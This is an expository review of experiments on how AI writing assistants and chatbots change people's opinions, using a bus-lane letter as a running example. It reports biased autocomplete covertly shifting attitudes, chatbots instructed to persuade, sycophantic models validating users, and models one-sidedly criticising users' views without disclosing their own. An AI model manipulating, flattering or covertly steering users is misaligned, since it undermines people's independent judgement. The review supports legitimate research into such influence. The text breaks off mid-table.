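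People with the hobbies assistant wrote an average of 19.6 words about their hobbies and interests, compared with 7.3 among those with the work assistant. The difference of 12.3 words fell only to 9.9 when Poddar and colleagues adjusted for how many words each person had accepted. This is what one would expect if reading suggestions affects topic choice even when people don't accept them. The adjustment gives up some of the benefit of random assignment, because the version a person received could affect how much they accepted. The two researchers who labelled the topics also knew which version each person had used, and this could have influenced borderline decisions.

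The assistant had less effect on how much people wrote about hospitality, because the task already called for it and people covered it at length whichever version they used. A bus-lane assistant that promotes parking might likewise have little effect in a town where everyone already complains about parking.

An assistant can also shift framing without anyone instructing it to. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha had 60 people in India and 58 in the US write about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and then write an email asking their boss for leave. They randomly assigned some participants to receive short suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was not instructed to favour either culture. The first food it suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival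 was always Christmas.

Most people ignored those first suggestions. Three of the 24 Indian participants without AI wrote about Christmas, as did five of the 36 with AI, almost the same proportion. The way participants wrote about Indian subjects seemed to change more. One essay written without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family during Diwali, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. An essay written with AI described Diwali as a time for lights, sweets, family gatherings and gifts. One person without AI explained how to make biryani in the Malabar style with nutmeg, while another with AI praised biryani's "rich flavors and spices". These are selected examples by different people, so they illustrate the change without measuring it.

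Agarwal and colleagues used embeddings to measure the similarity between Indian and American essays. Average similarity was 0.48 when neither group had AI and 0.54 when both did. A change in either group's writing could have caused this increase, so they also compared Indian essays written with AI to American essays written without it, and then did the reverse. Similarity increased about twice as much in the first comparison (0.22 standard deviations, against 0.12), which suggests that AI moved Indian writing further towards American writing than it moved American writing towards Indian.

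Both effects are small, and the statistical tests overstate their certainty because they treat every pair of essays as a separate observation. Pairing 24 Indian and 29 American participants on four tasks produces 2,784 scores, but each essay appears in many pairs.

The larger difficulty is that the participants' writing still contained AI-written text. On average, suggestions supplied about 53% of the characters in the AI-assisted essays by Indian participants. For the emails, a classifier's accuracy at telling Indian from American writers fell from 82.9% without AI to 60% with it. Agarwal and colleagues take this as evidence of a deep change in style, since the emails contained few explicit cultural references. But the assistant's most common suggestions for the emails included "finds you well", and the emails would also be harder to tell apart if many people accepted the same stock phrases.

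Researchers could use the logs to help settle this. Agarwal and colleagues had already worked out which characters came from suggestions, so researchers could delete those and repeat the comparison on what people typed. If the self-written sentences about Diwali had also moved from worship to gifts, that would be evidence that people's own framing had changed, beyond the wording the AI supplied.

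### What process logs cost and what they miss

A process log can reveal far more than a finished document. It includes sentences the writer deleted, which may be the ones they least want anyone to read. Keystroke timing is also sensitive. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) cites research that linked variation in typing rhythm to the progression of early Parkinson's disease, and another study that used keystrokes to classify 15 emotional states with 77–88% accuracy.

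To trace topics, researchers can discard the exact timings once they have split the writing at its pauses, and keep only the order of events. They still need the text and the suggestions. Cryptographic methods that aim to prove a person composed a text without revealing the underlying data would therefore not be enough, because they would hide the content researchers have to label.

People may also accept logging without knowing what it collects. Tran, Brown and Price (2026), in *I never knew what Provena did*, surveyed 73 students on a programming course that required them to use software that recorded how they wrote code. 70% would have been happy to keep using it, but only 56% said they understood what data it collected. Some worried that getting the code right first time would look like cheating. Writers with similar worries might add needless edits or avoid typing a sentence they had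 already composed in their heads, which would make the log a worse record of how they normally write.

The most serious gap is that the log misses anything done outside the program. Some of the students pointed out that a person could get an answer from AI and type it out by hand. Tran and colleagues note that this copying can leave traces, such as little active time and few changes of direction. But someone who has taken only an idea from a chatbot still has to find the words, so their pauses and revisions may look like anyone else's.

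*Humanly* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a writing platform that addresses part of the problem. The platform has a built-in AI assistant, records how writers use it, and notes when they leave the workspace and return. But researchers can't tell from a recorded ten-minute absence whether the writer consulted a chatbot, read a council report or took a break. In a small user study, some writers felt uneasy about such detailed recording.

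Researchers can ask participants for their chat histories and match the times to the writing log, but they depend on participants to provide every relevant conversation. If the resident discussed the bus lane with a chatbot on a phone the evening before and doesn't mention it, the log will show the resident typing a letter about parking, with no sign of the earlier conversation.

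## Measuring opinion change after writing with AI

Keystroke logs record what people write, not what they believe afterwards. To find out whether writing with an assistant changed the resident's opinion of the bus lane, a researcher has to ask, and the timing and setting of the question affect the answer. A good experiment has five steps:

1. Record people's opinions weeks before the writing task.
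2. Randomly assign some of them to write with an assistant that favours one side, and others to write alone.
3. Have another randomly chosen group read the assistant's arguments as a plain list and then write alone.
4. Hide the purpose by placing the important question among questions on unrelated subjects.
5. Ask for everyone's opinion again after they finish writing, and compare the groups.

The first step, asking for people's opinions before they write, makes the comparison more precise. People's existing opinions of a bus lane usually vary far more than the assistant's effect on them, and adjusting for the earlier answers removes much of that variation. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.7, the adjustment cuts the unexplained variance roughly in half (1 − 0.7² = 0.51), so about half as many participants give the same precision.

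Asking for people's opinions just before the task would be risky, because someone who has just rated the lane may feel bound by that rating. To avoid this, Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask people what they had thought before the study. But the assistants had affected these recollections too, by 14% of a standard deviation, which made the recollections a poor baseline. An answer given weeks earlier is a better one, because the assistant can't affect it and people are less likely to feel committed to it.

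### The first large experiment

The social media experiment that Jakesch and colleagues published in 2023 was the first large demonstration that writing with AI can change people's opinions. Of those who wrote with the positive assistant, 45% later said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Overall, the positive assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one shifted them by 0.19 in the other direction. A shift of 0.22 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 59th.

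The assistants had a larger effect on the posts themselves, about 0.5 standard deviations. This is unsurprising, since many posts included text that the writer had accepted from the AI. Judging the writers' opinions from their posts would have overestimated the change in opinion by a factor of more than two.

### Two experiments on political and social issues

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and four colleagues preregistered both experiments in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026), meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data.

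*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone. Others had an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. A survey afterwards mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated topics. People answered on a scale from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), and those with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote alone.

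In the second experiment, researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 participants weeks before the writing task. They randomly assigned each person one of four topics: the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now based on GPT-4, made suggestions that favoured a liberal or conservative position, depending on the topic. When one participant typed "In my view", it continued with an argument that the death penalty violates the US Constitution. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant again moved towards the position it favoured, while those of people who wrote alone did not shift in this way. The effect therefore extends beyond social media and school tests, and the opinions recorded beforehand make it unlikely that the groups differed from the start.

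### People who accepted no suggestions

About 30% of the people who had an assistant in the first experiment accepted none of its words, so their essays contained no text inserted from the AI. Their opinions are this experiment's closest measure of AI influence when no AI-written text remains.

Dolan reports that opinions also shifted among the 30% of participants who did not accept the suggestions. Williams-Ceci words it slightly differently, saying that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions". The average across all participants could shift even if the opinions of this 30% stayed the same. For example, if the overall average shift was 0.45 points and the 30% did not shift, the other 70% would have shifted by an average of about 0.64 points (0.45 ÷ 0.7).

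A shift among the 30% who refused every pro-testing suggestion would be strong evidence, because the most likely selection effect would make the shift look smaller. Jakesch and colleagues found that people accepted fewer suggestions when the assistant opposed their views, so this group probably included disproportionately many opponents of testing. Suppose the group would have averaged 2.7 without the assistant, compared with 3.0 for everyone, and averaged 3.1 after using it. The assistant would have moved them by 0.4, but comparing them with the people who wrote alone would show a shift of only 0.1.

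The estimate could still be biased, because these people chose to refuse suggestions. Bhat and colleagues interviewed one writer who thought a suggestion was fine but turned it down to put the point in their own way. Such writers may know more about the subject or be harder to persuade. Using opinions recorded weeks earlier, as in the second experiment, would correct for different starting opinions but not for differences in how easily people change their minds. The result would describe people who refuse suggestions, and might not apply to people who would normally accept them but were prevented from doing so.

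The comparison with the static list avoids this problem because the researchers randomly chose who read the list. The assistant moved opinions more than the list did. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, concludes that the information in the suggestions does not fully explain their influence. In the later version, Williams-Ceci and colleagues attribute part of the effect to people working the biased viewpoints into their own writing.

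That is plausible, but the list and the assistant differed in other ways. People read the list before they began writing, while the assistant's suggestions appeared as they wrote and continued their own sentences. Someone who paused ten times could have read 240 words of argument. A stricter test would show each person in the list group the same suggestions another participant had seen, at the same points in the task, in a side panel with no way to accept them. If the assistant still had a larger effect, the difference would be much more likely to come from using the suggestions in writing.

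### What people noticed

Most people did not think the assistants were biased. In the 2026 experiments, roughly three-quarters of people who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In 2023, only 10% of people whose opinion matched the assistant's noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. Even among those who disagreed, only 15% said it lacked knowledge or expertise.

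Most participants also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or their arguments. This is weaker evidence of unnoticed influence than it may seem, because most of them may not have changed their opinion. In 2023, the share who called social media good for society rose from 35% to 45%, which could have happened if just one person in ten changed their answer. The ratings of balance are stronger evidence, because the researchers had instructed the assistants to take a side and most of the full sentences the assistants suggested did so.

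### Why warnings may fail

In the second 2026 experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it straight afterwards, but neither reduced the shift in opinion. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that "nothing helped", according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Williams-Ceci had expected the warnings to work because similar ones have helped people resist misinformation.

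*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports similarly disappointing results from another warning. In the study, 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong lowered their trust in its moral qualities by 0.18 standard deviations. Their belief that they had been in the right fell by only 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.03. The label may therefore have had no effect on that belief, or it may have reduced it by 0.15, which Ibrahim and colleagues had set as the smallest effect worth detecting.

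Röttger and colleagues warned writers that AI tends to make their political opinions seem more extreme. The writers edited the AI's text no more often than before and were just as likely to prefer it to their own.

One possible reason is that a warning gives people grounds to doubt the assistant but doesn't supply the arguments it left out. A resident who knows the assistant is biased against bus lanes may check its claim about lost parking, find it true, and still not think of the passengers who would get to work sooner. A warning given after the letter is finished also can't change which reasons the resident considered while writing it.

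Other approaches might work better. Williams-Ceci suggests that warnings may need to appear alongside each biased suggestion. Naaman writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI, so he knows the original idea was his.

### How writing might change an opinion

Williams-Ceci names three psychological explanations and says the experiments could not distinguish between them. In the bus lane case, the explanations lead to different predictions about whose opinion should change most.

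| Explanation | What happens to the resident | Who should change most |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive dissonance | The letter conflicts with the resident's view, so the resident changes the view to match | People who wrote against an opinion they held |
| Self-perception | The resident had no firm view, and infers one from the letter | People with weak or vague opinions |
| Biased scanning | Arguments about parking come to mind more easily than arguments for the buses | People who thought most about one side's arguments |

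Dissonance probably isn't the whole explanation. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed mostly accepted suggestions they broadly agreed with, which would have created little conflict to resolve. Biased scanning most easily explains any shift among people who accepted nothing, since it requires only that they read the suggestions. But self-perception could also play a part, because the topic tracing in the same kind of task suggests that people also type more about the points an assistant raises, so their own sentences may have leaned towards its side.

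The static list had a weaker effect, which suggests that writing matters too, unless people read more of the AI's arguments when it offered them one at a time. Bhat and colleagues point to research on self-persuasion, which has found that people are swayed more by arguments they develop themselves than by arguments they receive from others. A resident who turns a suggestion about parking into a story about an elderly mother may become more convinced by it as a result.

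Jakesch and colleagues doubted that the suggestions worked mainly by giving people convincing new arguments. If the suggestions had worked that way, the posts would probably have drifted gradually towards the assistant's side, but the groups already differed in the first sentence. This is only weak evidence, because suggestions could appear while people were still writing that sentence, and one good argument may be enough to affect the rest of a short post.

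A better test would vary reading and writing separately. A researcher could show everyone suggestions about the bus lane, one-sided for half the people and balanced for the rest, with no way to accept them. The researcher would then ask each person to write against the lane, for it, or about something unrelated, such as a recipe, choosing the task at random. The researcher should ask people to write rather than order them to, because people who had no choice can attribute what they wrote to the order, and neither dissonance nor self-perception should then change their minds. Just before rating the lane, a random half of each group would list arguments for the side that the one-sided suggestions had left out.

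If biased scanning is enough to change opinions, the one-sided suggestions should shift opinions even among people who wrote about a recipe, and listing the missing arguments should shrink the shift. If only the people who wrote about the lane change their opinions, writing about it is necessary for the shift. The opinions recorded weeks earlier would then help distinguish between the other two explanations. Dissonance predicts the largest change among firm supporters of the lane who wrote against it, while self-perception predicts the largest change among people who had no clear view. More than one explanation could be right.

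### Would ordinary assistants do the same?

All these assistants were deliberately one-sided, so the experiments show what a slanted assistant can do, not what the average one does.

Ordinary models sometimes favour a side. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, put 220 contested questions to six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They made each model choose a side, then asked it in fresh conversations to help a user who leaned one way think the question through. When the user leaned against the model's choice, 46% of replies one-sidedly criticised the user's position, compared with 16% when the user leaned towards it. In 85% of the critical replies, the model did not disclose a view of its own.

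On public policy, Grok 4.6 tended to push its own view, three other models mostly supported whatever the user already thought, and the remaining two usually gave no verdict. Pradhan and colleagues studied only the models' advice. They didn't test writing assistants or measure whether anyone's opinion changed. But their results suggest that the usual measure of influence, an average shift towards one side, could miss the effect of models that reinforce what each user already thinks.

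Suppose half the residents rate the bus lane 2 and half rate it 4, and an assistant that agrees with everyone moves them to 1.7 and 4.3. The average is 3 before and after, although every resident's opinion has changed. A researcher could detect this by also measuring the average distance from the midpoint, which rises from 1 to 1.3. Röttger and colleagues found a related pattern in writing that people produced with ordinary AI models. Readers judged the writers' opinions to be 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident, though the writers' own opinions may not have changed.

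### Did participants say what the researchers wanted?

Participants who guess a study's purpose may give the answer they think the researchers want, which psychologists call a demand effect. When Jakesch and colleagues asked people what the study was about, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. If these people alone had produced the average shifts of 0.19 and 0.22 standard deviations, their opinions would have had to move by about 1.4 to 1.6 standard deviations on average, which is implausible. This doesn't rule out a demand effect, because people can respond to a cue without being able to describe it.

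The unrelated survey questions in the 2026 experiments made the purpose harder to guess. The warnings also help check whether people were just giving the answers they thought were expected. Once told that the assistant was biased, people doing this might have tried to show that they could resist it, but the shift in opinion was no smaller.

People may also have wanted their answers to be consistent with the essay they had just written. Someone who has argued for standardised testing may feel awkward about rating it poorly a few minutes later, even if their private opinion hasn't changed. Researchers could test this by asking again weeks later, in a survey that seems unrelated to the first.

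### How long the change lasts

A later survey would also help fill the largest gap in this evidence, which is that none of these writing experiments measured whether the change lasted. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift they caused was probably temporary.

The best clue to how long the change lasts comes from a study of chat, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either balanced or instructed to present it favourably. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 60% of that effect (0.101) remained three weeks later. A change that follows writing an essay with AI might last longer if people have put the opinion into their own words, or fade sooner if they were only matching their answers to the essay.

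The effects of repeated exposure could also add up. In the main experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot argued against users' views on universal basic income for eight weeks, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Opinions moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, and weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect. Four in ten of these users never encountered the subject.

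Someone drafting a letter about a bus lane has already chosen the subject, so a writing assistant can suggest an argument whenever they pause. But most of what people write is not about contested issues. The total effect on public opinion would depend on how often people write about such issues with suggestions switched on, which these writing experiments were not designed to measure.

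## Measuring opinion change after conversation, and telling learning from distortion

Conversation is the clearest case of influence without surviving text, because it can change someone's opinion without producing a document. Suppose the resident asks a chatbot about the bus lane, decides that the lane is a bad idea, and a week later ticks "oppose" on the council's consultation form. The form has no wording for a detector to examine, and there was no draft for a keystroke log to record. The co-writing experiments had to separate the effect of reading an argument from the effect of accepting a sentence. Studies of conversation also avoid this difficulty, because people who only talk have no suggested sentences to accept.

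### Comparing one conversation with another

A researcher can randomly assign some people to discuss the bus lane with a chatbot and others to discuss an unrelated subject. Both groups rate the lane before and after. The second group is needed because ten minutes of chat on any subject could affect the second rating, for instance by making people tired or friendlier towards AI. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) used travel as the unrelated subject in *DeliberationBench*. Half of their policy topics concerned rules for chatbots, so talking to a chatbot about anything might have informed people's answers. They also instructed the model to stay on travel, in case people who had just answered questions about policy steered the conversation back to it.

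This control doesn't account for the thinking people might have done alone. Someone chatting about beaches isn't spending ten minutes on tax policy, so part of the difference between the groups could come from thinking about the subject and not from what the chatbot said. A third group that spent the ten minutes writing private notes on tax policy would show how large that part is.

Comparing the average change in each group shows the direction and size of the conversation's effect. If average opposition to the lane on a 0–10 scale rises from 5.0 to 5.6 among people who discussed it, and from 5.0 to 5.1 among people who discussed travel, the conversation moved opinion 0.5 points against the lane. Opposite changes can cancel out in an average, so it also helps to measure how far each person moved in either direction. This measure needs a control group even more, because people rarely give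 the same answer twice. If each answer varies at random with a standard deviation of half a point, people will appear to move by 0.56 points on average even if nothing has influenced them.

The spread of opinion is the standard deviation across the group, which rises if a chatbot strengthens whatever view each person already held. To measure how long an effect lasts, researchers have to question both groups again. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) compares the effects of several kinds of interaction with those of a neutral conversation, immediately afterward and again two weeks later. A separate analysis tests how the differences changed over those two weeks, using only the 444 people who answered both times. Without that restriction, an effect could seem to last longer than it did if people the chatbot had not persuaded skipped the second survey.

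Opinions can be very stable over a single session. In the experiment on spoken conversations in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), the control group's answers before and after had a correlation of 0.94, and every group that talked to a language model shifted relative to the control group. Stable answers make small effects easier to detect. But some of the stability may come from people remembering and repeating their answers from a few minutes earlier, which would hide small changes in what they think.

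### Ordinary chatbots and informed deliberation

Hewitt and colleagues studied how chatbots that haven't been told to persuade change people's opinions, and whether the changes resemble those that follow an informed public discussion. For comparison, they used deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question competing experts. They then survey the citizens again.

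Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, each with 393 to 962 participants. Six topics covered taxes, benefits, voting and energy, with proposals such as a wealth tax and a monthly cash grant of $1,000 to every adult. The other six concerned AI, including how human-like chatbots should be. They left out some subjects, such as immigration, because the relevant facts had changed since the polls.

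The researchers recruited 4,088 US adults and randomly gave each person one topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters discussed their topic and a quarter discussed travel. In the topic conversations, the model's only standing instruction was not to reveal its name or maker. Participants could edit a suggested first message, which asked the chatbot to be a discussion partner. They sent an average of 6.6 messages over ten minutes.

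About 44% of those who discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. On a 0–10 scale, ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the general political questions and 1.30 on the questions about AI. Those figures include ordinary variation in people's answers, but the topic groups shifted significantly relative to the travel group.

Talking to a chatbot tended to move average support for a proposal in the same direction as the deliberative polls had. This association was statistically significant for the political questions (p = 0.02) and the AI questions (p = 0.01), and the researchers found no sign of it among people who talked about travel. The match is encouraging, but it has at least two possible explanations. Chatbots and deliberative polls may present people with the same good arguments, or the polls' briefing materials and the models' training data may share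 a slant.

Hewitt and colleagues found that the standard deviation of people's answers rose after the chatbot conversations, by 0.11 on the political questions and 0.10 on the AI questions, whereas deliberation had reduced it by 0.13. The evidence that chatting about the topic caused the rise is weak, because the difference from the travel group was not significant (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans had shrunk by 0.31 points after deliberation but barely changed after the conversations (+0.03). One possible reason is that chatbots tell people what they want to hear more often than fellow citizens with opposing views do, but the experiment didn't test this.

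The six models differed little in their effect on beliefs. Their effects differed significantly on only one of the 12 topics, US emissions targets, and that difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of topics tested. But users' ratings of the conversations differed considerably between models. They found DeepSeek V3.1 accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower than the other models on most of these qualities. A company that tracked only whether users liked its chatbot would therefore learn little about how the chatbot was changing their opinions.

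The similarity between models is less certain than it sounds, because with 12 topics and six models, only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model. A simple comparison of two groups that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, which would be very large for a ten-minute chat. The overall size of the shifts was similar across models, so very large differences are unlikely, but one model could still shift opinion on a particular proposal in a way this experiment would miss. All six models also date from 2025, and later ones may differ more.

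### Models instructed to persuade

Much of the other evidence comes from models told to take a side. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, in which 19 models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. Conversations averaged about nine minutes. Across the conditions tested, opinions ended an average of 9.4 points closer to the model's side on a 100-point scale than in the control group.

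Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved opinions by 6.9 points and a conversation with the same model moved them by 10.5, so the exchange itself added to the effect. Models persuaded most when told to use facts and evidence (10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told only to be as persuasive as possible). Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than one point.

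Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (published in *Nature*; discussed in Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). One of the researchers told Polskie Radio that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland the shifts averaged about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. Americans may have moved less because many already had firm opinions of both candidates.

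These figures measure something different from those for ordinary chatbots, though the two are easy to confuse. A movement of 0.94 on a 0–10 scale counts movement in any direction, including random variation, while one of 9.4 on a 0–100 scale is net movement towards one side after subtracting the control group's, so the two aren't equivalent even though they match when rescaled. Hewitt and colleagues describe their shifts as modest beside those in the persuasion experiments. People in Lin's experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, so the results may not carry over to campaigns, or to a resident who asks a chatbot for information.

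An opinion scale also doesn't measure what people do. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two later experiments, with 14,779 UK adults, in which models urged people to sign real petitions. Compared with a neutral conversation, this raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The combinations of model and instruction that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation across the 15 combinations was only 0.05, though with so few combinations a moderate correlation remains possible. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A chatbot could therefore get the resident to lodge an objection without changing their opinion of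 the bus lane.

### How much of the change lasts

Surveys that questioned people again a few weeks after the conversation found that part of the change lasts.

| Study | Subject | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Social media | Three weeks | About 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | UK political issues | One month | 36–42% |
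| Lin and colleagues, US experiment | Presidential candidates | About a month | About a third |

The studies used different models, subjects and samples, so the results in the table don't form a single curve. In each study, the effect shrank but didn't disappear. The remaining effect can still matter, because Vargiu and Nai note that even a shift of less than one percentage point in vote choices can be important in a close race. None of the three studies shows how much remains after several months. David Rand, who worked on both the *Science* and *Nature* papers, said in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that around half of the effect in Britain remained after a month, which is higher than the published range of 36–42%.

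Changes in moral judgement may last longer, according to two smaller studies. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people talked to a model that reasoned either from duties and rules or from consequences. Two weeks later, the shift towards rules had partly faded among the 60 people in the first group, while the shift towards consequences had not changed significantly among the 64 in the second. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot pushed people to judge behaviour more strictly. Their average immorality rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and was 4.67 two weeks later. The control group's average started much higher, at 5.40, and barely changed. Some of the rise could therefore be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low answers to be followed by more typical ones.

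### What a study of 83 people can support

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* compared chatbots that gave both sides, always disagreed or always agreed. Students discussed one question, whether economic growth helps environmental protection, with chatbots based on GPT-3.5. The researchers counted any move between supporting, opposing and having no clear view as a change of opinion.

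| Chatbot | People who changed their opinion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 9 of 29 | 31% |
| Opposing | 16 of 27 | 59% |
| Reinforcing | 9 of 27 | 33% |

The difference of 28 percentage points between the opposing and balanced chatbots is barely statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 53 points. If one fewer person had changed their mind after talking to the opposing chatbot, the difference would not have been significant. The paper's summary also reports a significantly larger effect for the opposing chatbot than for the reinforcing one, but the test in the results found no significant difference.

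The shares of 31% and 33% also don't show that balanced and reinforcing chatbots have the same effect, because with groups this small, the true shares could differ by more than 20 points in either direction. A study would need about 360 people per group to reliably distinguish 31% from 41%.

The 33% is also hard to interpret. Only four of the 83 participants began without a clear view, so at least five of the nine people who changed after talking to the reinforcing chatbot moved away from a position it had just supported. Perhaps they found its arguments weak or had never been sure of their position. The experiment supports only the conclusion that, for these students and this question, constant disagreement probably changed more minds than a balanced discussion did.

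### Biases that remain after the AI has gone

Psychologists had already studied lasting influence in tasks where every question has a correct answer. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to play clinicians and classify pictures of tissue by whether they contained more dark or more light cells. Some people saw advice from a fictitious AI that was right about most pictures but always wrong about those with a particular 40/60 mix of colours. In an experiment with 199 people, those who saw the advice misclassified 35% of these pictures, compared with 6% for those who didn't. After the advice stopped, people who had seen it still misclassified 18%, compared with 5% for those who hadn't.

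The people who had worked with the AI also extended its error to new cases. They saw five pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells and chose the AI's usual wrong answer for an average of 2.9 of them, compared with 2.2 in the other group. Vicente and Matute refer to long-term influence, but the unassisted phase was part of the same task, so the experiment shows only that the bias continued after the advice was removed.

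*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) found that people can absorb an AI's bias even when they answer before seeing its response. In the first experiment, people judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sadder, and people working alone said "more sad" 49.9% of the time. An AI trained on slightly biased human answers said it about 65% of the time. When people worked with this AI, the answers they gave before seeing its response were "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, and 61.4% by the last block of trials. People who saw other humans' answers showed no such drift.

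In another task, people estimated what share of moving dots was travelling to the right. A biased algorithm made their own estimates more biased, while an accurate one made them more accurate, and the two effects were equally strong on a standardised measure. Yet people believed that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. They learned from both algorithms, so a correct answer is needed to tell whether that learning improved or distorted their judgement.

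More recently, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that people picked up less of an AI's bias when a message stressed how often the AI was wrong than when it stressed how often the AI was right. A general warning about errors and bias also helped, though people who had worked with the AI still made more mistakes than people who had never seen its advice. Warnings made no difference with opinionated writing assistants. One likely reason they worked better here is that people who distrust advice about a tissue sample can check it by looking at the cells.

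Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests the opposite. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of human forecasters with those of language models across categories of question. Before ChatGPT appeared, the two correlated at 0.87. AI influence on the forecasters can't explain that correlation, which probably arose because models learn from human writing. If forecasters had since inherited the models' biases, the correlation should have stayed high or risen, but it fell to −0.28. The drop doesn't prove that forecasters resisted AI influence, because the types of question may have changed. Still, the earlier correlation shows that a shared bias is not in itself evidence that people got it from a machine.

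### When is a change of opinion a harm?

Opinions about bus lanes can't be checked against a correct answer the way diagnoses from tissue samples can. An experiment can establish that a conversation moved the resident by one point, but not whether the resident learned something or was misled. The researchers' instructions to the model don't settle this either. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers told ChatGPT to be as persuasive as it could, but also to argue for the consensus among academic economists and not to fabricate evidence, so someone who gave up a misconception as a result may well have learned something. There are four competing tests for deciding such cases.

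One test is whether the model's claims were true. Hackenburg and colleagues used AI, which they checked against professional fact-checkers, to rate 466,769 claims from their 2025 experiments, and found 81% accurate. The most persuasive conditions were less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims without becoming significantly more persuasive. Accuracy is an incomplete test because a chatbot can mislead people by choosing which true statements to make.

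A second test measures the quality of the reasons that changed someone's mind. Argyle's *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* describes an ideal in which opinions follow the better argument, but says this works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. Researchers could list the main considerations on each side and have raters record which ones the chatbot raised. This would show when a chatbot made true claims but left out important considerations, though someone would have to decide which considerations belong on the list.

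Endorsement on reflection lets people weigh the reasons for themselves. Researchers could show the resident what the chatbot left out and ask whether the new opinion still seems right. However, someone may approve of an opinion because the influence worked. Glickman and Sharot's participants were poor judges of how much a biased algorithm had affected them.

Hewitt and colleagues propose agreement with informed deliberation as the test. This is appealing because people who disagree about an issue such as bus lanes may still agree on what a fair discussion looks like. They acknowledge that experts have to choose the briefing materials, that polls go out of date, and that a chatbot might sometimes inform people better than a deliberative poll. They therefore recommend investigating large disagreements case by case, and advise against training models to match the polls.

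The tests can produce different results for the same conversation. Suppose the chatbot truthfully tells the resident that the lane will remove 30 parking spaces, send delivery vans into a side street and move the clinic's bus stop 200 metres, but doesn't mention that 4,000 bus passengers a day will save ten minutes each. The resident, who had been neutral, now opposes the lane. The resident still opposes it after learning about the passengers, because their elderly mother can't walk the extra 200 metres to the clinic. But a random sample of townspeople becomes more favourable to the lane after hearing both sides.

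| Test | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Learning | Every claim was true |
| Quality of reasons | Distortion | The chatbot left out the main benefit |
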